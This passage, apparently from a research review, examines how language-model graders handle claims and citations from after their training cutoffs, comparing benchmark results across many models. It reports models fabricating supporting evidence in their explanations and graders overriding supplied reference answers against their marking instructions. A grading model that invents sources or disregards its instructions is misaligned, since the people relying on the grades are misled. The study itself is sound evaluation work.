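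These percentages are rough. The two measures based on meaning agreed with human judgements on 76% and 82% of a sample, and Qwen's cutoff is unknown, so it may have seen news from late 2025. Even so, claims that rest on old facts can inflate a grader's score on a post-cutoff set. If 23% of the claims are of this kind, a grader that gets those right and guesses on the rest will score about 62%, and a reader may conclude that the grader can judge new events slightly better than chance.

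The same study has some of the few figures for newer models, although it let them search the web. Gemini 3.0 Pro was right on 71.4% of the claims it could probably have checked from memory and on 60.9% of the others. GPT-5.2 scored 61.0% and 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the claims come from the same three months, so this comparison avoids most of the problems with dividing claims by date, though claims that rest on old facts may still be easier to look up.

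He and colleagues then tested the models on the 154 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any model. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%. Fact-checkers had marked 68% of these claims as refuted, so answering "refuted" every time would have been more accurate than any of the six models. (It would have done much worse on the average F1 that the researchers preferred.)

Official cutoff dates can distort the comparison too. Pęzik and colleagues report that OpenAI declared a July 2024 cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, but they found that the model's performance on news questions had already dropped in September 2023. A study that used the official date would count the ten months of news after that drop as "before" the cutoff, and would understate the difference between the two periods.

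### Which error do graders make?

*CANDY* reports that small models tend to label most claims as misinformation, which would mean rejecting many true ones. Its results by topic imply the reverse for at least one of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, which correctly judged 82.8% of the culture claims (1,246 true and 323 false). A model that rejected most claims could not have scored above 71% on that set. Qwen's F1 of 28% fits a model that accepted nearly all the claims and caught few of the false ones.

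False acceptance also stands out in the explanations that models gave for their verdicts. Annotators compared 22,000 explanations with the fact-checkers' evidence and found flaws in 4,891, most often because the model had made something up. For example, one model confirmed a false claim that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, citing a police report and a statement from the local government. Fabrication and other factual errors made up a larger share of the flaws on post-cutoff claims. Phrasing the claim as a question helped. GPT-4o fabricated facts in only 14% of cases when the researchers did this with claims that had previously led it into error.

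The models seldom warned that their information might be out of date. On average they mentioned their training cutoff in fewer than 30% of cases, although Yi-large did so in more than 95%. These figures are for what the researchers call "contamination evaluations", which test claims from before the cutoff, where a warning matters less. In the same discussion, they don't give a separate figure for claims from after the cutoff, so it is unclear how often models give the warning when users most need it.

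Graders also reject true news. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) took 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's record of current events in 2024 and 2025. Every event happened after the cutoffs of all seven models they tested. They kept only claims that the models got wrong without evidence, so the initial error rate is 100% by design and doesn't measure how often graders reject true news in general.

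The researchers tested how persistent these false rejections were by asking the model for a verdict several times, then giving it a source confirming the claim.

| Model | Same wrong verdict every time, without evidence | Still wrong after seeing correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 94.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 42.8% |
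| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 2.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.9% | 63.7% |

GPT-4o-mini could not have known about any of these events, yet it gave the same wrong verdict every time on 86% of the claims. Checking whether a grader gives the same answer each time is therefore a poor way to catch its errors about recent news.

A grader that gives consistent verdicts can still accept correction. Qwen3-32B was wrong every time on 79% of the claims but accepted most of them once it saw the source, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less consistent verdicts and still rejected nearly three quarters. Llama 3 8B has the best result in the last column, but it seems to accept most of what it reads. In a separate test with altered evidence, it kept only 30% of the correct verdicts it had previously given every time. Whether searching the web makes a grader more accurate therefore depends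 partly on how the grader treats what it finds.

### Judging new claims by how they try to persuade

A grader that knows nothing about an event can still examine the persuasion strategies used in a claim about it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and grouped the strategies into 13 kinds, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They turned the results into a briefing that describes each kind, how common it is and which kinds tend to occur together.

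The briefing was tested on GPT-4o-mini with 280 claims about eight events after its October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o had invented 240 of the claims, and the other 40 were true claims from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini played the part of 50 US adults, using profiles built from real survey answers, and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. This is quite different from ordinary grading, where the model gives its own verdict, but it does provide separate ratings for true and invented claims.

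Without a briefing, the true claims averaged 4.03 and the invented ones 3.25, a gap of 0.77 before rounding. The researchers also asked the model, in a separate step, what it was relying on for each claim. The gap was 1.27 for inventions where it reported general knowledge of the topic, and only 0.28 for those where it reported no reliable factual basis. Both comparisons use the same 40 true claims, so the whole difference comes from the inventions. The model must have given them an average of about 2.8 where it knew something about the topic and 3.8 where it didn't. Less knowledge made it more willing to believe fabrications. (The model may also have been more likely to report relevant knowledge when a claim struck it as implausible.)

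The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims to 4.69 and lowered that of invented ones to 2.63. It widened the gap between them by 1.38 points where the model reported no factual basis and by 1.19 where it reported general knowledge. Guo, Ye and colleagues think signs of persuasion substitute for missing facts, which would explain why the briefing helped most where the model knew least. Simply asking the model whether the claim was accurate, to the best of its knowledge, left the overall gap at 0.77, as one would expect if the model had no knowledge to draw on.

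The briefing included a caveat that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim and doesn't show whether it is true. The model was to judge plausibility separately from style and be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of persuasive devices. When the researchers left this caveat out, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of invented ones did not fall. On claims where it had no factual basis, the gap between the two ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.44. With the caveat restored, the gap was 1.96.

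This is probably because true news uses many of the same strategies. About 65% of the fact-checked claims appealed to authority, but an accurate report that quotes a minister does too. The briefing asked the model to name the strategies in a claim before rating it, and a model that treats each one as evidence of falsehood will also mark down true claims.

GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem. The strategy information alone widened its gap to 1.61, and adding the caveat widened it to 2.06. The chance that it rated a random true claim above a random invented one was 68% with no briefing, about 82% with the strategy information alone, and about 81% with the caveat added. So the caveat spread out the model's ratings but did not make it better at telling which claims were true.

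These gains may not carry over well to checking the answers of other models. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims as misinformation, while the true ones came from news and official sources, so differences in style could often show which claims were false. A chatbot that gets the date of a merger wrong or invents a reference usually does so in the same flat prose as the rest of its answer, so looking for persuasive language would not help a grader find the error.

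## Genuine and invented references: tests of citation checkers

Chatbots sometimes invent references, and authors who trust them can cite papers that don't exist. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that the company GPTZero scanned all 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers that had passed peer review. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that GPTZero was also promoting its new citation checker. However, anyone can look up the references GPTZero listed.

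ICLR, another leading AI conference, ran an automated checker on papers submitted for 2026. The checker searched bibliographic databases and the web for the references, and ICLR (2026) reported that it wrongly flagged a considerable share of genuine references. Translating the title of a foreign-language paper into English, for instance, was enough to trigger a flag. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected papers in which they confirmed invented references, and authors could appeal.

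References are useful for testing graders because researchers can usually check in databases whether the people named published the paper in the stated place and year. Most papers are also obscure, and many are newer than the grader's training data. Researchers can mix known numbers of genuine and false references to measure, in one test, how often a grader rejects genuine references and how often it accepts false ones.

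### Twelve models without tools

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) collects 1,036 genuine references and 1,490 false ones. Nearly all the genuine ones come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The false ones contain 14 types of error. Some have crude errors, such as an author called John Doe or a publication year in the future. Others change one detail of a real paper by naming the wrong conference, listing another paper's authors, or altering a word or two of the title, as in "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Others describe papers that never existed. The researchers made most of the false references by altering real ones, had language models write some of the rest, and took 108 from published papers.

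Twelve models judged the references without looking anything up. The percentages are based on a public set of 606 false references and 513 genuine ones, and exclude any that a model marked "uncertain". The prompt allowed that answer, but the models in the table gave it for at most 3% of references.

| Model | False references rejected | Genuine references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
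| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same share of the false references, but DeepSeek rejected more than four times as many genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely rejected a genuine reference but accepted more than half of the false ones. Four small Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of all references, usually with a stated confidence of 95%.

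These percentages depend heavily on the prompt. In a test on 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false rejections from 58% to 21%, but the model also caught fewer false references (72% instead of 91%). The ranking of the models hardly changed. The percentages also change over time, even under the same model name. With the same prompt and settings, Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, when it also caught more of the false ones.

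The checkers may have relied on signs that have little to do with whether a paper exists. Averaged over 18 checkers, some of which used tools, the false rejection rate ranged from 9% for papers from the CVPR conference to 44% for papers from ICML, which is also a major conference. Every genuine CVPR reference included a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication, while none of the ICML ones did. Kim and colleagues think this explains the difference.

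### Which false references get through

Graders most often missed references with another paper's authors or a slightly altered title. The median model caught about half of the first type and two thirds of the second, but at least 81% of each of the other nine main types. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the swapped authors and 58% of the altered titles. Spotting either error requires exact knowledge of the paper's authors or title. Vague familiarity isn't enough, because nearly everything in the reference is real. Models differed widely in this knowledge, or in how readily they used it. Opus 4.7 caught 94% of the swapped authors and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 11%.

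Entirely invented papers with realistic details were easier, and GPT-5.1 rejected 93% of them. A person may have to search several databases before concluding that a paper doesn't exist, but a grader can reject a paper because it doesn't recognise it. Graders also fail to recognise many genuine papers, which would explain why GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of the genuine ones too.

The 93% may overstate performance, because a script assembled many of the invented papers from random authors and stock titles. GPT-5.1 caught only 66% of the 90 false references that language models had written. It had written most of the 90 itself, and they included other types of error as well as invented papers.

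For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues used references that ChatGPT had produced in an earlier study by Walters and Wilder. That study asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics, and Walters and Wilder checked every reference by hand. The set contains 139 references to invented articles, 30 that get a detail of a real article wrong, and 172 that are correct. All the real articles were published before the training cutoffs of the four models tested.

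GPT-5.1 rejected 96% of the articles ChatGPT had invented, but also 29% of the genuine ones. Sonnet 4.6 also rejected 96% of the invented articles, but only 6% of the genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected just 3% of the genuine articles, but only 35% of the invented ones. Qwen3-235B rejected all the invented articles, but also 86% of the genuine ones.

False references from better chatbots may be harder for graders to catch. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer whole articles than GPT-3.5 and more often got a detail of a real article wrong.

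An audit of the benchmark found 52 genuine papers that the researchers had originally labelled as false, in some cases because a model asked to invent a paper had produced a real one. Kim and colleagues then had three models judge these 52 papers along with 80 false references from published work. The majority vote, which counted "uncertain" as a rejection, was right on 97.5% of the false references but only 33% of the genuine papers. The 52 papers are an unusually hard sample, but the result agrees with Yue and Vance's finding that graders tend to reject the same correct answers.

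### Papers from after the training cutoff

A second set contains 300 genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 false references. The table gives the share of genuine references that each model rejected. Both columns come from tests in May 2026, so the Claude figures for older papers are lower than those in the first table.

| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
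|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, rejected 56% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. It also rejected 96% of the false references in this set, but so would any grader that rejects nearly everything. A later cutoff helped. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends in August 2025, rejected 57% of the genuine 2025 papers and 28% of those from 2024, even though its training data covers that year.

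The two Claude models' scores held steady, but that doesn't show they can judge papers they know nothing about. Their training cutoffs are the latest of the twelve models' (Kim and colleagues put them at no later than August 2025 for Sonnet and October 2025 for Opus), so many of the papers may be older than the cutoffs. The genuine references also come from DBLP, whose records are public and may be in the training data. A grader that has memorised a paper's record will accept the paper, and so will score the same as a grader that doesn't know the paper but is cautious about calling it fake.

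To separate these explanations, the researchers gave models the title and year of 150 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. Opus could name most of the authors for 29% of the papers. It accepted 91% of those and 84% of the rest, so its acceptances don't seem to depend much on recall. Sonnet's acceptances did depend on recall. It accepted 87% of the papers it could recall and 50% of the others. The test probably understates what the models know, though, since Opus may have recognised papers whose authors it couldn't name.

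Papers from 2026 are a better test, because they are newer than the training data of both models. Opus rejected 95% of genuine biomedical papers from 2026 and Sonnet rejected 96%, compared with 12.5% and 9.9% of biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, so the unfamiliar field can't explain the higher rates. Nine other models rejected at least 99% of the 2026 papers. Fifteen of the 18 checkers rejected every one of 35 genuine preprints from February 2026.

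In 89% of the false rejections of new biomedical papers, the model flagged the date as being in the future. The prompt included a check on whether the year made sense but didn't give the current year. Stating the current date might prevent many of these errors, but a grader without tools still couldn't verify whether a particular 2026 paper exists.

Kim and colleagues instead added to the prompt a reminder that the model's training data has a cutoff and an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the paper could be newer or if the model couldn't recall it with confidence. The false rejection rates in the table exclude references on which the model abstained.

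| Model | False rejections, 2024–2025, usual prompt | False rejections, 2024–2025, with reminder | Abstentions, 2024–2025, with reminder | Abstentions, 2021–2023, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1 stopped rejecting genuine papers mainly because it abstained on most references. It judged only about 25 of the 448 newer ones and fewer than half of the older ones. Qwen abstained on almost all references, old and new. Only Sonnet abstained often on newer papers while still judging most of the older ones. Even with Sonnet, someone would have to check about half of the newer references another way.

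### When few references are invented, most flags are wrong

Gemini 2.5 Pro's false rejection rate of 5.0% is the lowest of the twelve models, but it is still too high for screening papers in which nearly every reference is genuine. If a conference checked 1,000 references and 20 were invented, Gemini would correctly flag about 9.5 of the invented ones (47.6%) and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 genuine ones (5.0%), so only 16% of its flags would be right.

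Let *b* be the base rate of invented references, *d* the share of them that the grader catches and *f* the share of genuine references it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is *db*/(*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), and the number of correct flags for each wrong one is *d*/*f* multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*). For Gemini, *d*/*f* is about 9.5. At a base rate of 2%, *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1/49, so Gemini raises roughly one correct flag for every five wrong ones.

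Catching more of the invented references doesn't help if false rejections rise faster. Opus 4.7 would catch 18 of the 20 but wrongly flag about 151 genuine references, so 11% of its flags would be right. The figure is 4% for GPT-5.1 and under 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For half of a grader's flags to be right, its detection rate *d* would have to be 49 times its false rejection rate *f*, so a grader that caught every invented reference could wrongly flag only about 2% of the genuine ones.

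The 2% is an assumption, and for a conference like NeurIPS it may be far too high. GPTZero found about 100 invented references in 4,841 papers. If each paper has about 50 references, which is the estimate that Kim and colleagues use, that is 0.04% of the total. At that rate, only about one in 250 of Gemini's flags would be right. (GPTZero may have missed many, so the true rate could be higher.)

In chatbot answers, Walters and Wilder found that 18% of GPT-4's references and 55% of GPT-3.5's were fabricated. If 20% of references were fabricated, about 60% of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct. The same grader could therefore be useful for checking a chatbot's reading list but a poor choice for screening conference submissions.

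### Looking references up

In tests by Kim and colleagues, two graders rejected more genuine references when they could check bibliographic databases. GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five searches per reference in several databases. It caught 97% of the false references, up from 84%, but its false rejections rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6 used bibtex-updater, a program by the same researchers that compares a reference with database records. It caught 99% of the false references but rejected 43% of the genuine ones, compared with 13% when it judged from memory.

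The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, but no database lists every paper. To isolate this problem, the researchers searched three databases for each title and applied fixed rules to the results, without a language model. Flagging a reference if any database had no match caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging it only if all three had no match flagged just 5% of the genuine references but caught only 25% of the false ones. Many false references give the title of a real paper and get something else wrong, so a title search finds a match.

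The best results came from running bibtex-updater first and using a model only for the references the program couldn't classify. The program classified 882 of the 1,119 references, and Sonnet 4.6, which could look things up, checked the other 237. Together they caught 99% of the false references and rejected 3.7% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were false, about 35% of their flags would be correct, which is twice Gemini's figure.

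That is probably close to a best case, because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark and included a genuine reference only if databases could confirm it. On 152 genuine biomedical references, the program alone gave no verdict on 71%. Combined with Sonnet, it gave a verdict on all of them but wrongly rejected 19%.

A model can also disregard what a lookup finds. When the researchers put bibtex-updater's findings into GPT-5.1's prompt, GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the swapped authors, compared with 98.5% for bibtex-updater alone. GPT-5.1 tended to treat the mismatches as database errors.

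Conferences disagree on which of these errors count as hallucinated references. Kim and colleagues report that ICML's 2026 instructions don't count a swapped author list or the wrong venue, whereas ICLR included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The choice affects which checker scores best. If flagging a real paper with a wrong venue or an incomplete author list counts as a mistake, bibtex-updater alone scores better than the combination with Sonnet.

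### Fake citations attached to true claims

A reference can also change how a model responds to the claim it is cited to support. An earlier experiment, FalseCite, found that models made more errors when invented citations were attached to false claims. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, added true claims and real citations. They used 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and presented them with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. A grader with the correct labels then marked each response as hallucinated or not.

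A fabricated citation made all seven models more likely to get a true claim wrong.

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 |

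Khurana and colleagues interpret this as models denying correct facts. They also call it the worst condition for every model, but Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini the increase was 15.6 points, so most of the effect came from the presence of a citation, real or not.

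A fabricated citation seems to make some models stricter about all claims, true or false. When a claim came with one, Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini made more errors on true claims but fewer on false ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both, so they became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

It is not entirely clear what the models got wrong, because each response received a single label that doesn't distinguish between denying the claim and questioning the citation. A model can reasonably object to an invented source even if the claim is true. This problem is most serious for general knowledge, where even the real citations came from unrelated papers in other fields. The effect was also largest there, with Llama and Claude Haiku getting more than 77% of true claims wrong when given a fabricated citation. Legal claims were the least affected.

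The prestige of the source made almost no difference, and an invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The format of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was generally the riskiest format. Giving only an author's name and a year did the least harm in six of the seven models.

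## Experiments that give the grader an answer key or a record

Giving a grader a fact it lacks can prevent mistakes. For example, expert reference answers helped graders mark finance questions they couldn't answer themselves. But this only works if the grader uses the supplied fact, even when it conflicts with the grader's stored knowledge or with other material it was given.

Two studies from 2026 deliberately gave graders an answer key or a record that conflicted with other information they had. In one, many graders overrode reference answers that contradicted what they had learned in training. In the other, graders relied on an incomplete record even though they had documents that could have revealed the gap.

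### Swapped reference answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders on about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA, SciQ (science) and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one of the same type. A random swap used the answer to another question. For example, one changed the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a mistake a person might make, in this case the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers discarded any plausible swap that one of the graders judged correct.

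Each question also had two full-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. The graders marked each answer against each reference. The right verdict depended only on whether the answer agreed with the reference, so "Jens Lehmann" counted as correct when the reference was Jens Lehmann.

Lee and colleagues subtract a grader's accuracy with the swapped references (*A*ₛ) from its accuracy with the original ones (*A*ₒ). The gap, *A*ₒ − *A*ₛ, is zero for a grader that only compares the answer with the reference, and it grows as the grader's own knowledge interferes more.

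On SciQ, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The last two columns of the table show how each grader treated the two kinds of answer when the reference was swapped.

| Grader (SciQ, random swaps) | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference | Rejected answers that contradicted it |
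|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to chance, because it rejected nearly every answer. It seems to have accepted an answer only when both the reference and its stored knowledge supported it, and no answer had both after a swap. Qwen3 4B seems to have accepted an answer when either one supported it, so it passed most answers of both kinds. If the new reference were right because the world had changed, GPT-4o would reject up-to-date answers, while Qwen3 4B would accept outdated ones.

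### Model size, reasoning and prompts

Lee and colleagues conclude that every grader they tested is vulnerable and that using a larger model doesn't help. Their results support this only for models that don't reason before answering, and even for those models the results are mixed. Among the Qwen 2.5 graders, the gap for random swaps on SciQ grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 at 72 billion, but on PopQA it shrank from 15.0 to 7.3.

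Reasoning made more difference than size. Qwen3 30B had a gap of 49.3 points on SciQ, while the version trained to reason had a gap of 13.8. Reasoning helped the 4-billion-parameter model much less, reducing its gap from 44.3 to 40.0. GPT-5, another reasoning model, released in August 2025, never lost more than 2.8 points on any question set with either kind of swap. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of current graders, but GPT-5's results make that doubtful.

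The researchers tested different prompts only on GPT-4o, and none solved the problem. One prompt told the grader that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must not override the reference. This cut the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but barely changed the gap for plausible swaps (22.0 to 20.2). Worked examples of marking against swapped references didn't help on SciQ.

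Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets, but widened it to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from random swaps where this prompt had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference. For instance, when the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o replied that the correct answer should be Shere Khan, which was right about the book but broke the marking instructions.

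### Graders override the reference less when they know less

Graders were more likely to follow a swapped reference when they had little knowledge that contradicted it. For questions about people, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with one of the 50 most-viewed or 50 least-viewed people in PopQA, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Every grader had a larger gap with the famous names. A grader with extensive knowledge of Dwayne Johnson can rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man more easily than it can rule out someone who rarely appeared in its training data.

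The gap was also small for FreshQA's fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change. It almost disappeared when the researchers chose questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the grader's answer as the new reference. This suggests graders can follow the marking instructions and depart from them mainly when the reference conflicts with what they recall.

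If so, a correct reference should help most where graders need it most, on rare entities and recent events. The evidence for rare entities is indirect, because the experiment varied the fame of the name in the reference, not the fame of the question's subject. A comparison of two question sets is consistent with this prediction. GPT-4o's own answers disagreed with the original reference on about 10% of SciQ questions and 36% of PopQA questions, and random swaps lowered its score as a grader by 48.7 points on SciQ but only 27.1 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to PopQA's large share of "who" questions, which still make sense with a different name as the answer.

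One earlier study found that models updated changing facts less readily than stable ones, and another found the opposite. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, applied each study's method to the other's data. On the second study's data, which was built around facts that really change, both methods showed that such facts were easier to update. The first study's data gave mixed results, perhaps because that study identified changing facts by their number of Wikipedia edits and so misclassified some stable ones. The models were small and were answering questions rather than grading, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding.

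A grader that follows its answer key because it knows nothing about the subject will also follow a wrong key. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models passages containing false answers about events after their training cutoffs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini repeated more than 91% of the false answers, even when prompted to verify the information. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a grader that knows nothing about an event has no better way to spot an error in its answer key.

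### How a real change differs from a swap

A reference updated after a real change is true and usually plausible, unlike a swapped reference, which is false. A new world champion, for example, will be a racing driver or a chess player, not a name from an unrelated question. A grader can also accept that its own information is out of date and the reference is current, but it can't reconcile Bing Russell with *The Jungle Book* that way.

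Replacing FreshQA reference answers with plausible alternatives is probably the closest match to a real change in the facts. There, GPT-4o rejected 99% of the answers that matched the original reference, so it would seldom accept outdated answers. But it failed to accept about 20% of the answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 accepted all the answers that matched the new reference and rejected 99% of those that matched the original.

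Models seem to change their answers more readily when the correction is real than when it is made up. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions they had got wrong. The three main models tested kept their old answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases. An earlier study that put false names into documents found rates of up to 20% on one set of questions and 75% on another.

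Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared in the document. This could matter for grading, because a grader marking an outdated response has the old answer in its input.

When the references are correct, conflicts with stored knowledge are probably uncommon. Calderon and colleagues used a marking prompt adapted from the same source as Lee and colleagues' prompt, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Gemini occasionally drew on outside knowledge. (Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so this doesn't rule out shared errors.)

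Overriding a reference can be useful, since answer keys contain mistakes. But the prompt in the swapping experiment allowed only "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a grader could not report that the reference looked wrong.

### A record with half its entries missing

The second study used material that was mostly correct but incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked graders to check whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. They used internet standards known as RFCs because the publisher's index records which RFC replaced which. RFC 6312, for example, advises on using a newer kind of internet address in mobile networks. It came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

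The researchers chose 48 such replacements. For each one, they wrote an answer that cited the old document after it had been replaced, an error that a grader should flag. Graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence that mentioned the replacement removed from the abstracts. They could also receive a line from a record giving the cited document's status.

Catching the 48 outdated citations is not enough to show that a grader is checking anything, because one that flagged every old document would catch them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make the general point that a grader must change its verdict when the substance changes and keep it when the substance stays the same. Shah and colleagues therefore matched each outdated citation with three correct answers:

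- one that cites the new document;
- one that cites the old document, but for a date before its replacement;
- one that cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer document has updated without replacing.

In a pilot, these controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was a bad grader. It flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old document for a date when it was still current. The four graders in the main experiment flagged at most three of those answers.

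With a correct record, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so we learn little about the graders from this result. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each grader caught, counting only cases where it gave the right reason.

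| Grader | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four graders did worse with the record than without it. In most of the misses, the grader passed the answer without raising any problem. In one case the new document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", and Gemini still passed an answer citing RFC 1142.

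The wording "no replacement recorded" is true, since it describes only the record, but graders who saw it still missed the errors they had stopped catching. So a record can mislead these graders without explicitly stating anything false. Shah and colleagues suggest that a grader may trust the record because the task presents it as authoritative, give it more weight because it is short and explicit, or treat it as part of the question. They can't tell which explanation is right.

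The sample is small. A second random set of 24 missing entries gave the same pattern, with Gemini falling from 22 to 4 and Claude from 19 to 12, but half of them were also in the first set. In the pilot, which removed different entries, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts. The drop for each grader is well supported, but the ranking of the graders is not.

### Warning the grader that the record is incomplete

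A warning that the record omitted some replacements brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude back to about their text-only results but did little for Gemma. The false alarms also came back. The next table shows how many of the 48 updated but still valid documents each grader wrongly described as replaced or not yet published.

| Grader | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
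|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct about all of these documents. If the graders had weighed the record against the text in each case, the warning should have restored catches without restoring so many false alarms. Instead, they seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

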